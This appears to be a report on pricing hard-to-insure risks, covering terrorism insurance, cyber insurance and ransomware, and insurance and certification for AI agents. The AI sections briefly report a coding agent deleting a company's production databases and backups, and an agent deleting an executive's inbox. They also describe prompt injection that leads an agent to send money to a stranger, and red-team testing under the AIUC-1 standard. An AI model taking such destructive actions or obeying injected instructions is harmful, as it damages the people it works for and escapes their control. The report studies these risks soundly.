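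The price can depend heavily on how the modeller combines the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a major attack at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The ordinary average is 7.6%, while the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five numbers) is about 4.6%. Either method is defensible, but the first gives an expected loss two-thirds higher. The experts may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements.

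Woo offered a partial check on such guesses. Each additional person in a plot gives the police another chance to discover it. If each member had a 5% chance of giving the plot away, a group of five would stay undetected about 77% of the time and a group of 19 about 38% of the time. This suggests that attacks needing many people will succeed less often than small ones. However, the 5% is itself a guess, and the real chance depends on the quality of the police work.

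### When one owner's safety depends on another's

In the example of the tower and the shopping centre, one owner's protection harms the other. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied cases in which one party's protection helps others. In their 2003 paper on interdependent security, airlines transfer bags to each other without screening them again. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb that another airline failed to find.

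Suppose two airlines would each lose $100 million if a bomb destroyed one of their planes. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a 10% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 20% chance that a bag transferred from it will destroy the plane. Screening costs $9 million. These chances are far too high for real airlines, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

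| | Expected loss if this airline screens | Expected loss if it doesn't | Saving from screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other airline screens | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| The other airline doesn't | $20m | $28m | $8m |

Screening costs an airline $9 million and reduces its expected loss by $10 million if the other airline also screens, so it is worth paying for. If the other airline doesn't screen, the reduction is only $8 million, because a bomb transferred from that airline might destroy the plane anyway. Both airlines may therefore choose not to screen and face an expected loss of $28 million each, although they would spend only $9 million each if both screened.

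An insurer that covered only one of the airlines would have little reason to reward it for screening. A single insurer covering both could offer a discount that made screening worthwhile, and a regulator could require screening. The insurer or regulator therefore has to know whether protecting one customer will endanger the others or make them safer.

### Limiting the loss in one place

Insurers can avoid relying on an estimate of how often attacks will happen by limiting how much they cover in any one area, which is called managing accumulation. They choose an attack of a given size, such as a truck bomb at a particular address, and add up the losses it would cause across their policies. If the total is more than they can afford, they stop selling cover nearby or buy reinsurance.

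For example, an insurer with $1.5 billion in capital that covers 40 buildings on one block for $50 million each could lose $2 billion in one attack and go bankrupt. If it covers only eight of them, it can lose at most $400 million. Its expected loss is then $4 million a year if the annual chance of such an attack is 1%, and $0.4 million if the chance is 0.1%. An insurer that doesn't know which estimate is right may still charge ten times too much or too little, but one attack won't bankrupt it.

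Government reviews suggest that insurers trust the models more for measuring accumulation than for pricing. In 2006 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee led by the Treasury, found that insurers had become better at measuring it but had little confidence in estimates of how often attacks would occur. The Treasury's recent exercises similarly ask insurers what they would lose in a specified attack, set in Newark in 2025 and Ashburn in 2026.

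The backstop and accumulation limits reinforce each other. Sartain (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, told a House subcommittee that the programme limits each insurer's possible losses, so the insurer can quantify its exposure and offer cover. An insurer can do this without knowing the chance of an attack.

### What customers pay

Terrorism cover has been cheap and fairly popular under the Act. According to Webel, about 78% of customers bought it in 2019, paying a total of $3.7 billion, or about 1.7% of eligible premiums. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 totaled about $64.1 billion, or between 1% and 2% of eligible premiums, excluding captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. The office says that take-up has declined somewhat recently, but that most policies still include some terrorism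 cover.

Those premiums average about $2.8 billion a year, which is within the range of $0.6 billion to $7 billion that 23 quiet years can support, so the record isn't enough to tell whether the price is too high or too low. The absence of claims doesn't prove that insurers have overcharged, because one attack like that of 11 September would cost almost as much as they have collected since 2003. American insurers have mostly counted the premiums as income in the years they earned them, whereas Pool Re has built up reserves.

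The price of terrorism insurance may also be a poor guide to the danger, because it has stayed at a similar share of premiums while the threat, the defences and the government's share of losses have all changed.

### Whether the backstop fills a gap or hides the price

Supporters note that reinsurers withdrew in both countries after large losses, and that the private market has not replaced the American scheme in more than two decades. The Congressional Research Service (2026) sees little apparent success in developing a longer-term private solution. The government can borrow after an attack and spread the cost over many years, which a private insurer facing bankruptcy can't do. It also has intelligence that insurers never see. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told Hemenway that insurers can't get data on attempted attacks for national security reasons,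 and that terrorists change their plans to counter defences.

Property owners also say that the Act keeps loans available. BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners and managers, says that a two-week lapse in the Act in 2014–2015 caused technical loan defaults and slowed financing. However, BOMA wants the Act renewed, and a two-week lapse is too short to show what insurers would do if the Act ended permanently.

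Critics answer that nobody knows whether a private market would have developed, because insurers have had government reinsurance since 2002 and, unlike Pool Re, the American government charges nothing for it in advance. Private reinsurers have to compete with that, so the Act may be part of the reason they are absent. Webel notes that the Bush administration opposed expanding the Act, the Obama administration proposed scaling it back, and the Consumer Federation of America has questioned the need for it.

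Congress has reduced the government's role over time. The trigger rose from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million in 2020. The industry figure used for recoupment rose from $42.7 billion in 2022 to $58.7 billion in 2026, mostly because premiums grew. Cover remained widely available throughout, which is some evidence that insurers could bear more than Congress first expected. But these changes all came during a period without a major attack, when insurers had the least reason to withdraw.

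Critics also argue that cheap cover weakens the incentive to protect buildings. It does in principle, but that incentive would probably be weak anyway. If a business pays $100,000 a year for insurance and terrorism cover is 1.7% of that, the cover costs $1,700. Even if the business installed barriers and its insurer halved that charge, it would save $850 a year, too little to pay for many barriers. Without the backstop, terrorism cover might cost several times as much, but probably only owners of prominent buildings in large cities would save enough to have a strong incentive. If attackers switch targets, some of the owners' protection would move the danger to their neighbours.

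RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2014 that for attacks costing up to about $50 billion the government would probably spend less with the Act than without it. The government would recover its payments under the Act, and without the Act more uninsured owners would need disaster aid. The criticism that the Act subsidises insurers is stronger for larger attacks, where the Treasury might recover only part of what it paid and insurers have paid nothing for the protection.

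Congress could answer much of that criticism by charging insurers in advance for the top layer of cover, as Britain does. It would still have to guess the right charge, but businesses in the most exposed places would see some of the cost before an attack. People who propose a backstop for AI losses face the same choice between charging in advance and collecting afterwards.

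## Cyber insurance and ransomware

Unlike terrorism insurers, which have too few losses to learn from, American cyber insurers now receive tens of thousands of claims a year. Their prices still lagged badly when criminals found a more profitable method.

A cyber policy covers a business's costs from a computer attack, such as restoring data, lost income and lawsuits from people whose details leaked. Many policies also cover ransoms. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. Early versions spread indiscriminately and usually demanded a few hundred dollars. From about 2018, organised gangs broke into particular companies, encrypted whole networks and set the ransom by what the victim could afford. In the second half of 2020, according to *Cyber Market Report 2024* (2024), they turned to "double extortion", also stealing the data and threatening to publish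 it. Some gangs leased their software to other criminals, who no longer needed the skill to write their own.

This raised the frequency and severity of losses together, because larger ransoms attracted more attackers. If both tripled, the expected loss rose ninefold.

### Loss ratios and premiums since 2017

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims divided by its earned premiums, and the remainder has to cover expenses and profit. The table's first figures come from the *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. The NAIC's loss ratios are averages for the 20 largest insurance groups. The 2022 ratio is Fitch's figure for stand-alone policies, reported in ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Cyber Insurance Maintains Strong Profits; Premium Growth Slows* (2024). Later ratios come from the rating agency AM Best. The average premium is total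 premiums divided by the number of policies, using the NAIC's counts.

| Year | Loss ratio | Premiums written | Change in premiums | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | $1.89bn | +12.9% | |
| 2018 | 35.3% | $2.03bn | +7.3% | |
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.26bn | +11.5% | $683 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.75bn | +21.7% | $685 |
| 2021 | 66.4% | $4.83bn | +75.3% | $1,288 |
| 2022 | 43% | $7.26bn | +50.5% | $1,856 |
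| 2023 | 41.6% | $7.25bn | −0.2% | $1,659 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $7.08bn | −2.3% | $1,621 |
| 2025 | 53.0% | about $7.5bn | about +6% | |

In 2020 insurers collected almost the same amount per policy as the year before, and their loss ratio rose by half. In 2021 they nearly doubled the average premium, but the ratio hardly moved because claims were still growing and higher premiums take time to affect it. Insurers earn a premium gradually over the life of the policy, so by the end of December they have earned only a quarter of the premium on a one-year policy sold on 1 October. American insurers wrote $4.8 billion of cyber premiums in 2021 but earned only $3.6 billion.

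Price surveys show the peak more sharply. The broker Marsh found that US cyber prices rose 130% in the last quarter of 2021, according to Insurance Insider US's *US cyber pricing soars 130% in Q4, Finpro accelerates*. A year later the rise had slowed to 28%, as Marsh (2023) reported, and by the second quarter of 2023 prices were falling. The Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers, whose survey covers different clients, never found a rise close to 130%. Its figure for the third quarter of 2021 was 27.6%, a record at the time, according to Insurance Insider US's *Commercial P&C rate increases accelerate to 8.9% in Q3*.

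Ransomware increased sharply in 2023, and claims for policyholders' own losses rose by 50%, according to Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*. The loss ratio stayed low anyway, because premiums had more than doubled since 2020. The share of extortion victims who paid also fell, from 85% in 2019 to 32% in 2024, according to *Cyber Market Report 2024*.

The loss ratio has risen since then while prices have continued to fall. In *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026), AM Best's Christopher Graham contrasts this with the earlier surge, when insurers raised prices immediately. Ransomware is only part of the reason the loss ratio has risen. Claims by third parties, such as customers suing over leaked data, are rising by 30%, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), and they take longer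 to settle. The newest figures suggest that the price cuts may be ending. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Marsh's index for the third quarter of 2026 shows cyber prices flat in the US and down 4% globally.

Analysts disagree about how much the market grew in 2025. Fitch puts premium growth at nearly 11% and attributes it to more policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). AM Best thinks most of the increase came from insurers moving existing business into the United States. Both counts are incomplete because many large companies now insure themselves through captives, which don't appear in the NAIC's data.

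### Conditions for getting cover

Insurers changed their requirements as well as their prices. Before 2020, a company could often buy cyber cover after answering a few questions. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that by the third quarter of 2021, some brokers said their clients could not get cover without the security measures an insurer specified. Insurers commonly asked for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and for backups kept offline, where an intruder can't encrypt them.

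Insurers also cut policy limits, often to between $1 million and $3 million even for existing customers, according to the NAIC. The rise in the average premium therefore understates the price increase, since customers were also getting less cover. Many policies added a sublimit for ransomware, which is a lower cap on that one kind of loss. Insurance Day's *US cyber rates moderate in Q3* reports that insurers imposed these even on clients with clean loss histories.

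Some policies also have a co-payment. Suppose a policy covers up to $5 million in general but sets a $1 million sublimit and a 50% co-payment for ransomware. After a $1.6 million attack, the insurer pays $800,000. After a $4 million attack, half the loss would be $2 million, but the sublimit caps the payment at $1 million. The company bears the other $3 million, so it has a strong reason to maintain its backups.

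A condition is useful only if the client meets it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) notes that some policies exclude losses caused by a failure to maintain adequate security. Such clauses protect the insurer but leave customers unsure whether the policy will pay.

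Insurers can check some questionnaire answers by scanning a client's systems from outside, as anyone on the internet can. A scan shows which programs a company exposes and whether any are out of date. The insurer can repeat the scan during the policy and warn the client about a new weakness, whereas the questionnaire describes the company on the day someone filled it in. A scan can't show whether the offline backups work.

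### Which controls go with fewer claims

In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their records of cyber incidents. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident than those that did not. Multi-factor authentication helped only when a company used it everywhere that mattered, and then made an incident about 1.4 times less likely.

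Microsoft researchers, also in 2023, found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of account takeover by about 99%. The two results are compatible because Microsoft counted accounts while Marsh McLennan counted companies, and a gang that can't use a stolen password may find another way into the same company.

Neither result is a randomised trial, and selection could produce much of the difference between companies. Suppose well-run companies have a 1% chance of an attack each year and badly run ones 4%, and that some control has no effect at all. If 80% of the companies with the control are well run, against 20% of those without it, their rates of attack will be

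with the control: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

without it: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%

The useless control appears to halve the risk. Selection can also make security look less effective than it is, because companies that expect attacks, or have just suffered one, buy more of it. In a 2021 review of the research, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme discussed studies in which better-protected organisations appeared to have more incidents.

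Data gathered from outside a company avoid dishonest answers but not selection effects. According to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), Marsh McLennan and the security company Searchlight Cyber found that organisations mentioned on the dark web, the hidden sites where criminals trade data, were more likely to file a claim. Insurers can use this link to set prices whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that removing the mentions would prevent attacks, because large companies may attract both more mentions and more criminals.

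Like fire insurers before it, a cyber insurer sees no claims from the customers it turns away, so it can't tell whether its conditions exclude the right customers. It could learn more by sending security warnings to a randomly chosen half of its clients a few months before the rest and comparing the two groups' claims.

### Whether insurance raises ransoms

Fire insurance can tempt an owner to commit arson, but cyber insurance might also encourage attacks by outsiders, because a criminal who knows that a company is insured may target it or demand a larger ransom. In a 2021 interview, a representative of the REvil gang said it liked to attack insured companies and would break into insurers to identify their customers. He had an interest in frightening victims, so his statement is weak evidence of what the gang did.

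Better evidence comes from Tom Meurs and colleagues (2023), who studied several hundred ransomware attacks known to the Dutch police or to a company that helps victims recover. They modelled the victim's decision in two steps, first whether to pay and then how much. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but when they did pay, they paid about 2.8 times as much. Victims with backups they could restore were far less likely to pay.

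If insurance causes that difference, a gang gains a lot by finding out who has it. In an invented example where 30% of victims pay and the average uninsured payment is $200,000, an uninsured victim is worth $60,000 to the gang on average, and an insured one is worth $168,000. The extra $108,000 would pay for many hours of searching stolen files for a policy. A ransomware sublimit reduces this gain, because a gang that reads the policy also learns how little the insurer will pay.

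The difference may have other causes. Insured companies tend to be larger, and a statistical adjustment for size may not account for how urgently they need their systems back. The sample also leaves out victims who told nobody. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, interviewed insurers, police and others, and reported in 2023 that they found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. The Dutch result is consistent with this, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the payments.

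Ransom payments have also fallen while insurance remained common. The average payment by American clients of Aon, another broker, fell by 77% in 2024, according to the NAIC. This doesn't fit easily with the simple claim that insurance encourages ransomware. But better backups could have outweighed the effect of insurance, and Aon's figures don't show what the same victims would have paid without a policy.

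### Kidnap insurance

Kidnap insurers face the same danger and seem to have contained it. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland argues that they hold ransoms down by coordinating. A small group of insurers, most of them in the Lloyd's market in London, sells nearly all the cover, and each knows that paying a large ransom will raise the demands all of them face later.

The family or employer must therefore keep the policy secret and raise the ransom itself before the insurer reimburses it, so it bargains like someone without insurance. The insurer provides an experienced negotiator, who raises the offer slowly, by smaller amounts each time, to convince the kidnappers that no more money is coming.

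Ransomware insurers also use negotiators. The NAIC repeats figures from Arctic Wolf, which credits professional negotiators with cutting payments by 64% and avoiding payment in 70% of cases, but Arctic Wolf is a security company that sells help to victims. Slow bargaining costs ransomware insurers much more than it costs kidnap insurers, because a company with encrypted systems loses income every day and its policy usually covers that loss.

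Suppose a company loses $200,000 a day and the decryption key would let it recover ten days sooner. Paying a $1.5 million ransom would avoid $2 million in losses, so refusing would cost its insurer $500,000. If refusing would also reduce future ransoms across the market by $2 million, an insurer that covered every customer should refuse. But 152 insurance groups reported cyber business to the NAIC for 2021, and Chubb, the largest in 2024, had only about 8% of the market. Its share of the benefit would be about $160,000, so it would do better to pay.

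### One attack that hits many clients

Most ransomware attacks hit one company at a time. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting product to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no working way to recover their files. The American government later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, and Western governments blamed Russia's military.

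An insurer can't learn from ordinary years how much to charge for an attack that hits all its clients at once. Suppose it has 10,000 clients, and each year each client has a 0.5% chance of being attacked separately, and there is a 0.5% chance that one attack hits all of them. The insurer receives about 50 claims in most years, but 10,000 in about one year out of 200. The long-run average is about 100 claims a year, so an insurer that bases its premium on ordinary years charges about half of what it needs.

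The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion in losses from the NotPetya attack under policies that covered its property against all risks not specifically excluded. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court agreed in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion concerned military action, not an attack on a civilian company through accounting software. The insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case.

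The property insurers had not charged specifically for this risk. The industry calls such unintended cover "silent cyber" and has been rewriting policies to remove it. In August 2022, Lloyd's went further and told its insurers that stand-alone cyber policies beginning or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude, at a minimum, losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The policies also had to set out how the insurer and the customer would decide whether a state was responsible.

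That last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack, and a company with no working computers can't wait that long for its claim to be settled. The exclusion also solves only part of the problem, because criminals without government backing could spread a program just as widely. Widespread disruption can also happen without an attacker, as it did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses worldwide.

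Insurers limit the number of buildings they cover on one street, but they can't easily see which clients depend on the same software. Many insurers pass the risk to reinsurers, which took 50% to 65% of global cyber premiums in 2022. The NAIC warns that the five largest reinsurers write about 62% of cyber reinsurance, so insurers could run short of cover if one or two withdrew, much as they did when reinsurers withdrew after 11 September. InsuranceNewsNet's *Treasury's Federal Insurance Office Releases Annual Report On The Insurance Industry* reports that the US Treasury has also asked for views on a federal response to catastrophic cyber losses.

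### What the premiums followed

If premiums had tracked attackers' behavior, they should have risen when the gangs changed their methods. The next table shows each year's change in the average premium alongside the previous year's loss ratio.

| Year | Loss ratio the year before | Change in average premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 44.6% | +0.4% |
| 2021 | 66.9% | +88% |
| 2022 | 66.4% | +44% |
| 2023 | 43% | −11% |
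| 2024 | 41.6% | −2% |

Prices rose after bad years and fell after good ones. Five years is a short record, and the 2023 figure exaggerates the fall. Tokio Marine HCC (2024), an insurer, notes that some of that year's growth in policies may be cover that insurers had not previously reported. Two insurers added about 340,000 policies, three-quarters of the total increase, and without them the average premium would have fallen by roughly 3%. The pattern remains, and Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes insurance as inherently a business in which premiums lag the actual cost of claims.

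Prices continued to fall in 2025 after the loss ratio had risen to 48.7%, so past claims don't fully explain them. Competition is the likely reason. More insurers had entered the market after two profitable years, and none could raise its prices alone without losing customers. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* includes a scenario in which continued underpricing leads to a correction like the one in 2021.

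Insurers' conditions for coverage reflected attackers' effort more closely than premiums did. A company with tested offline backups is as hard to break into as before but much less likely to pay a ransom, and one that closes an exposed entry point takes longer to break into. Insurers still based those conditions on past attacks. After insurers and companies had spent years strengthening logins, criminals turned to deceiving people. The NAIC cites a 442% rise in 2024 in "vishing", or deception by telephone, and a surge in calls to company help desks from criminals posing as staff. Nobody has shown that the controls caused the shift, but a questionnaire written in 2021 would have missed much of it, just as a fixed set of attacks used to test an AI model can miss methods developed later.

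Attackers' costs have also been falling for reasons unrelated to clients' security. According to the NAIC, criminal services now let people with little skill compromise thousands of accounts for as little as $30. An insurer that rated only its clients' defences would have no reason to change its prices as these costs fell.

Insurers still made money without predicting any of this. Fitch calculated that the loss ratio on stand-alone cyber policies averaged 48% over the nine years to 2023, including the two bad years. Most policies last a year, so an insurer that had misjudged the gangs could raise its price, lower its limit or add a condition at the next renewal. The attacks in those years also mostly hit one company at a time, which gave insurers time to correct their mistakes.

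## Insurance policies and certificates for AI systems

Cyber insurers could correct their mistakes because they received thousands of claims a year. Insurers of AI systems have far fewer claims to learn from. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, which could cost the industry about $100 million in total. Some are for accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and others are lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI.

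AI rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks, but it would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims. Allianz thinks claims data understate the danger because insurers may record AI losses under other headings, such as cyber or product liability.

### Policies that don't mention AI

Most of businesses' AI cover comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. If a company's chatbot libels a competitor, an ordinary general liability policy may pay, even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent cover, as they did with cyber losses. Carrier Management reported in February 2026 that general liability insurers weren't modeling or pricing AI risks.

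*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, published the report with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers, brokers and universities. The broker Aon gives the same 90% figure, but the two are probably a single estimate, because an Aon executive co-authored the report.

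AIUC would gain if businesses bought specialist AI cover. Some industry figures call its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI until somebody has quantified and managed the risk. The 90% figure is hard to check because insurers don't keep separate records of cover they never meant to sell. Insurers' requests to exclude AI are better evidence that the exposure is real, since an insurer that thought it trivial would have little reason to ask.

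Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising and personal injury, which includes libel, so the insurer still covers physical harm. WR Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for any claim tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

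Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its own exclusions immediately, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. The count is therefore better evidence of insurers' interest in excluding AI risks than of how many customers have lost cover.

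Small differences in wording can greatly change what a policy excludes. An exclusion of claims "for" AI-generated output is fairly narrow, while one for claims "arising out of" it might apply to a loss in which AI played only an incidental part. The law firm Fenwick notes that insurers can also narrow cover without an obvious AI exclusion, by changing definitions or the questions on an application form.

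### Policies for models that make mistakes

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, insures companies that build or use AI models against the models' errors. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, says every statistical model has some uncertainty and no technical measure can fully prevent errors, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the policy limit is up to $50 million, in an article that appears in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

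Insurance against an AI system's ordinary errors is close to insurance against accidental fire. Suppose a software company promises that its model will misread no more than 2% of invoices, and an insurer agrees to pay for any errors above that rate. The insurer can estimate the rate beforehand from a random sample of invoices. Errors on different invoices will be mostly unrelated if the model and the kinds of invoice stay the same.

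Other insurers sell variations on this cover. Armilla, a specialist, tests a model for vulnerabilities and reviews the client's risk management before offering cover, and it does not insure medical diagnostics or mental health applications. HSB, a division of Munich Re, sells a liability policy to small and medium businesses. In one of its example claims, a customer floods a kitchen or bathroom after following a chatbot's installation guide. Founder Shield, a broker, offers professional liability policies that cover a client's losses when AI malfunctions or invents facts.

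Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. Insurers have good reason for this restriction, because a random sample supports a price only while the system stays the same. But developers often update their models, so a customer could end up paying to cover a version it no longer uses. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large language models.

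### Attackers, and agents with valid access

Cyber insurers have mostly moved towards covering AI explicitly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, leading cyber insurers now specify that they cover security failures caused by AI, and that their cover for fraudulent transfers includes those made on a deepfake's instructions. In 2024, criminals took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by impersonating executives on a deepfake video call. However, the limit for AI claims may be much lower than the main limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cover that could receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

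Cyber insurance policies generally assume that someone gained access without permission. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, along with the backups. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used a valid access token with more permissions than it needed, so there was no intruder and a cyber policy might not have applied.

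An AI performance policy might not have paid either. If an agent completes 9,999 tasks correctly and deletes the company's data on the next one, its error rate is 0.01%, far below any threshold the insurer is likely to set. A policy that pays for individual errors would suit this loss better, but only if it covered damage to the company's own data.

The closest existing equivalent may be insurance against employees misusing the access their employer gave them. Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax that a commercial real estate firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to buy a special policy instead.

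The table shows where four kinds of loss would probably fall. The answers depend on the wording of each policy.

| Loss | Deliberate attacker? | Most likely cover |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer wrong advice | No | AI error policy, or silent cover under an older policy |
| Criminals use a deepfake to obtain a payment | Yes | Cyber or crime policy |
| An agent obeys a hidden instruction in an email and sends money to a stranger | Yes, but the agent has valid access | Cyber or crime policy, if the wording treats the instruction as a security failure or fraud |
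| An agent deletes its own company's data | No | Possibly none |

Prompt injection also fits badly into the four categories that Allianz uses for AI losses. Allianz calls a loss "direct" if an AI system's own wrong action is the main cause, and "AI-accelerated" if AI helps someone carry out malicious activity. The third loss in the table fits partly into both. The other two categories cover wider problems in which AI plays a part, such as misleading claims about AI, and losses that grow because a business depends on AI. An underwriter who sorted claims this way could easily group hijacked agents with agents that made mistakes without being attacked, although the two risks need different prices.

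Insurers disagree about which type of policy should cover AI risks. At a conference in Philadelphia, an executive at Berkley Cyber Risk Solutions said AI was more a matter for directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability. An HSB manager thought that some AI risks did not yet fit a specific type of policy, and warned insurers against adding them to existing policies without assessing them. Daniel Roth, who handles cyber claims at Axa XL, said that an insurer may never know whether AI was involved in a breach, according to Fakti's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence*.

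### Setting a price from simulated tests

Without many past claims, insurers often base their prices for AI cover on simulations of how likely errors are, the Wall Street Journal reports. In an invented example, an agent handles 200,000 refund requests a year. The insurer runs it on 2,000 simulated requests, and it wrongly pays four of them, or 0.2%. If the average wrong payment is $150, the expected loss is

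200,000 × 0.2% × $150 = $60,000 a year

Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about $16,000 to $153,000. But simulated requests cost little to run, so the insurer can create its own loss record more easily than in any other line of insurance in this report. If it runs 20,000 requests instead and 40 go wrong, the interval narrows to between about $43,000 and $82,000.

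Now suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster. Fraudsters succeed 5% of the time and choose larger refunds, averaging $2,000, so the 200 fraudulent requests a year add $20,000 to the expected loss. If the 20,000 simulated requests contain the same share of fraud, only 20 of them will be fraudulent and about one will succeed, far too few to estimate the fraudsters' success rate.

A larger sample would fix that problem, but only for last year's fraudsters. If someone posts a method that works half the time and fraudulent requests rise to 2,000, the loss from fraud becomes

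2,000 × 50% × $2,000 = $2 million

The agent is the same one the insurer tested, and its error rate on ordinary requests is still 0.2%. The full calculation has two parts:

expected loss = (ordinary requests × failure frequency × average loss) + (attempted attacks × attack success rate × loss the attacker chooses)

Simulated ordinary requests give a good estimate of how often the agent fails in ordinary use. A red team can estimate how often attacks succeed for the methods and number of attempts it uses. Neither test measures how many people will attack or how much they will try to take. Those figures depend on what the agent can give away, how quickly the company notices attacks, and whether somebody has published a working method.

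The insurer can control some of these directly. If the company limited each refund to $200, the same 1,000 successful frauds would cost $200,000 instead of $2 million, though fraudsters might respond with more requests. A policy limit of $500,000 would cap the insurer's loss. An underwriter who can't estimate the second part of the formula can still sell cover if the agent's permissions and the policy limit keep that part small.

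Records of an agent's real work could supplement the simulations. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing an agent's risk from traces, the step-by-step logs of its tasks. Traces would capture real customers and any attackers who had already appeared, but not attack methods that nobody had yet used. They also have to be good enough to reconstruct what happened. The magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance statisticians, describes agents' audit trails as thin and their behaviour as nondeterministic, meaning the same task may go differently each time. One of its examples is an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory.

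### The AIUC-1 certificate

A certificate could spare each insurer from testing every agent itself. AIUC offers one for AI agents, called AIUC-1. Its co-founders include Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, and Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Fortune (2025), they planned to provide the insurance, audits and certification that businesses need before they use AI agents.

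The July 2026 version of the standard appears in full in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Under requirement B001, a company should list the kinds of attack it faces and run adversarial tests at least quarterly. The standard's examples include prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious use of the agent's tools. The company should also keep records and assign people to fix what the tests find. Under other requirements, it must hire outside experts at least quarterly to test for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools.

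| Question | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Who runs the technical tests for the certificate? | AIUC |
| Who checks the company's controls? | Outside auditors accredited for AIUC-1 |
| Who issues the certificate? | AIUC |
| How often do testers repeat the tests? | At least every three months |
| How many attempts does the attacker get? | Not stated |
| What skill, time or money does the attacker have? | Not stated |
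| What success rate counts as a pass? | Not stated |
| How does the result change the premium? | Not stated |

AIUC-1's requirements and controls don't specify whether a certified agent must face one attempt per scenario or a thousand, though AIUC keeps the detailed evidence requirements in an online registry and its testers may use their own thresholds. By contrast, even the cheapest class of tool-resistant safe is rated to resist a list of tools for a set number of minutes. One of the few performance figures in AIUC-1 is a 10% change in test scores, which it gives as an example of a change that someone should formally approve.

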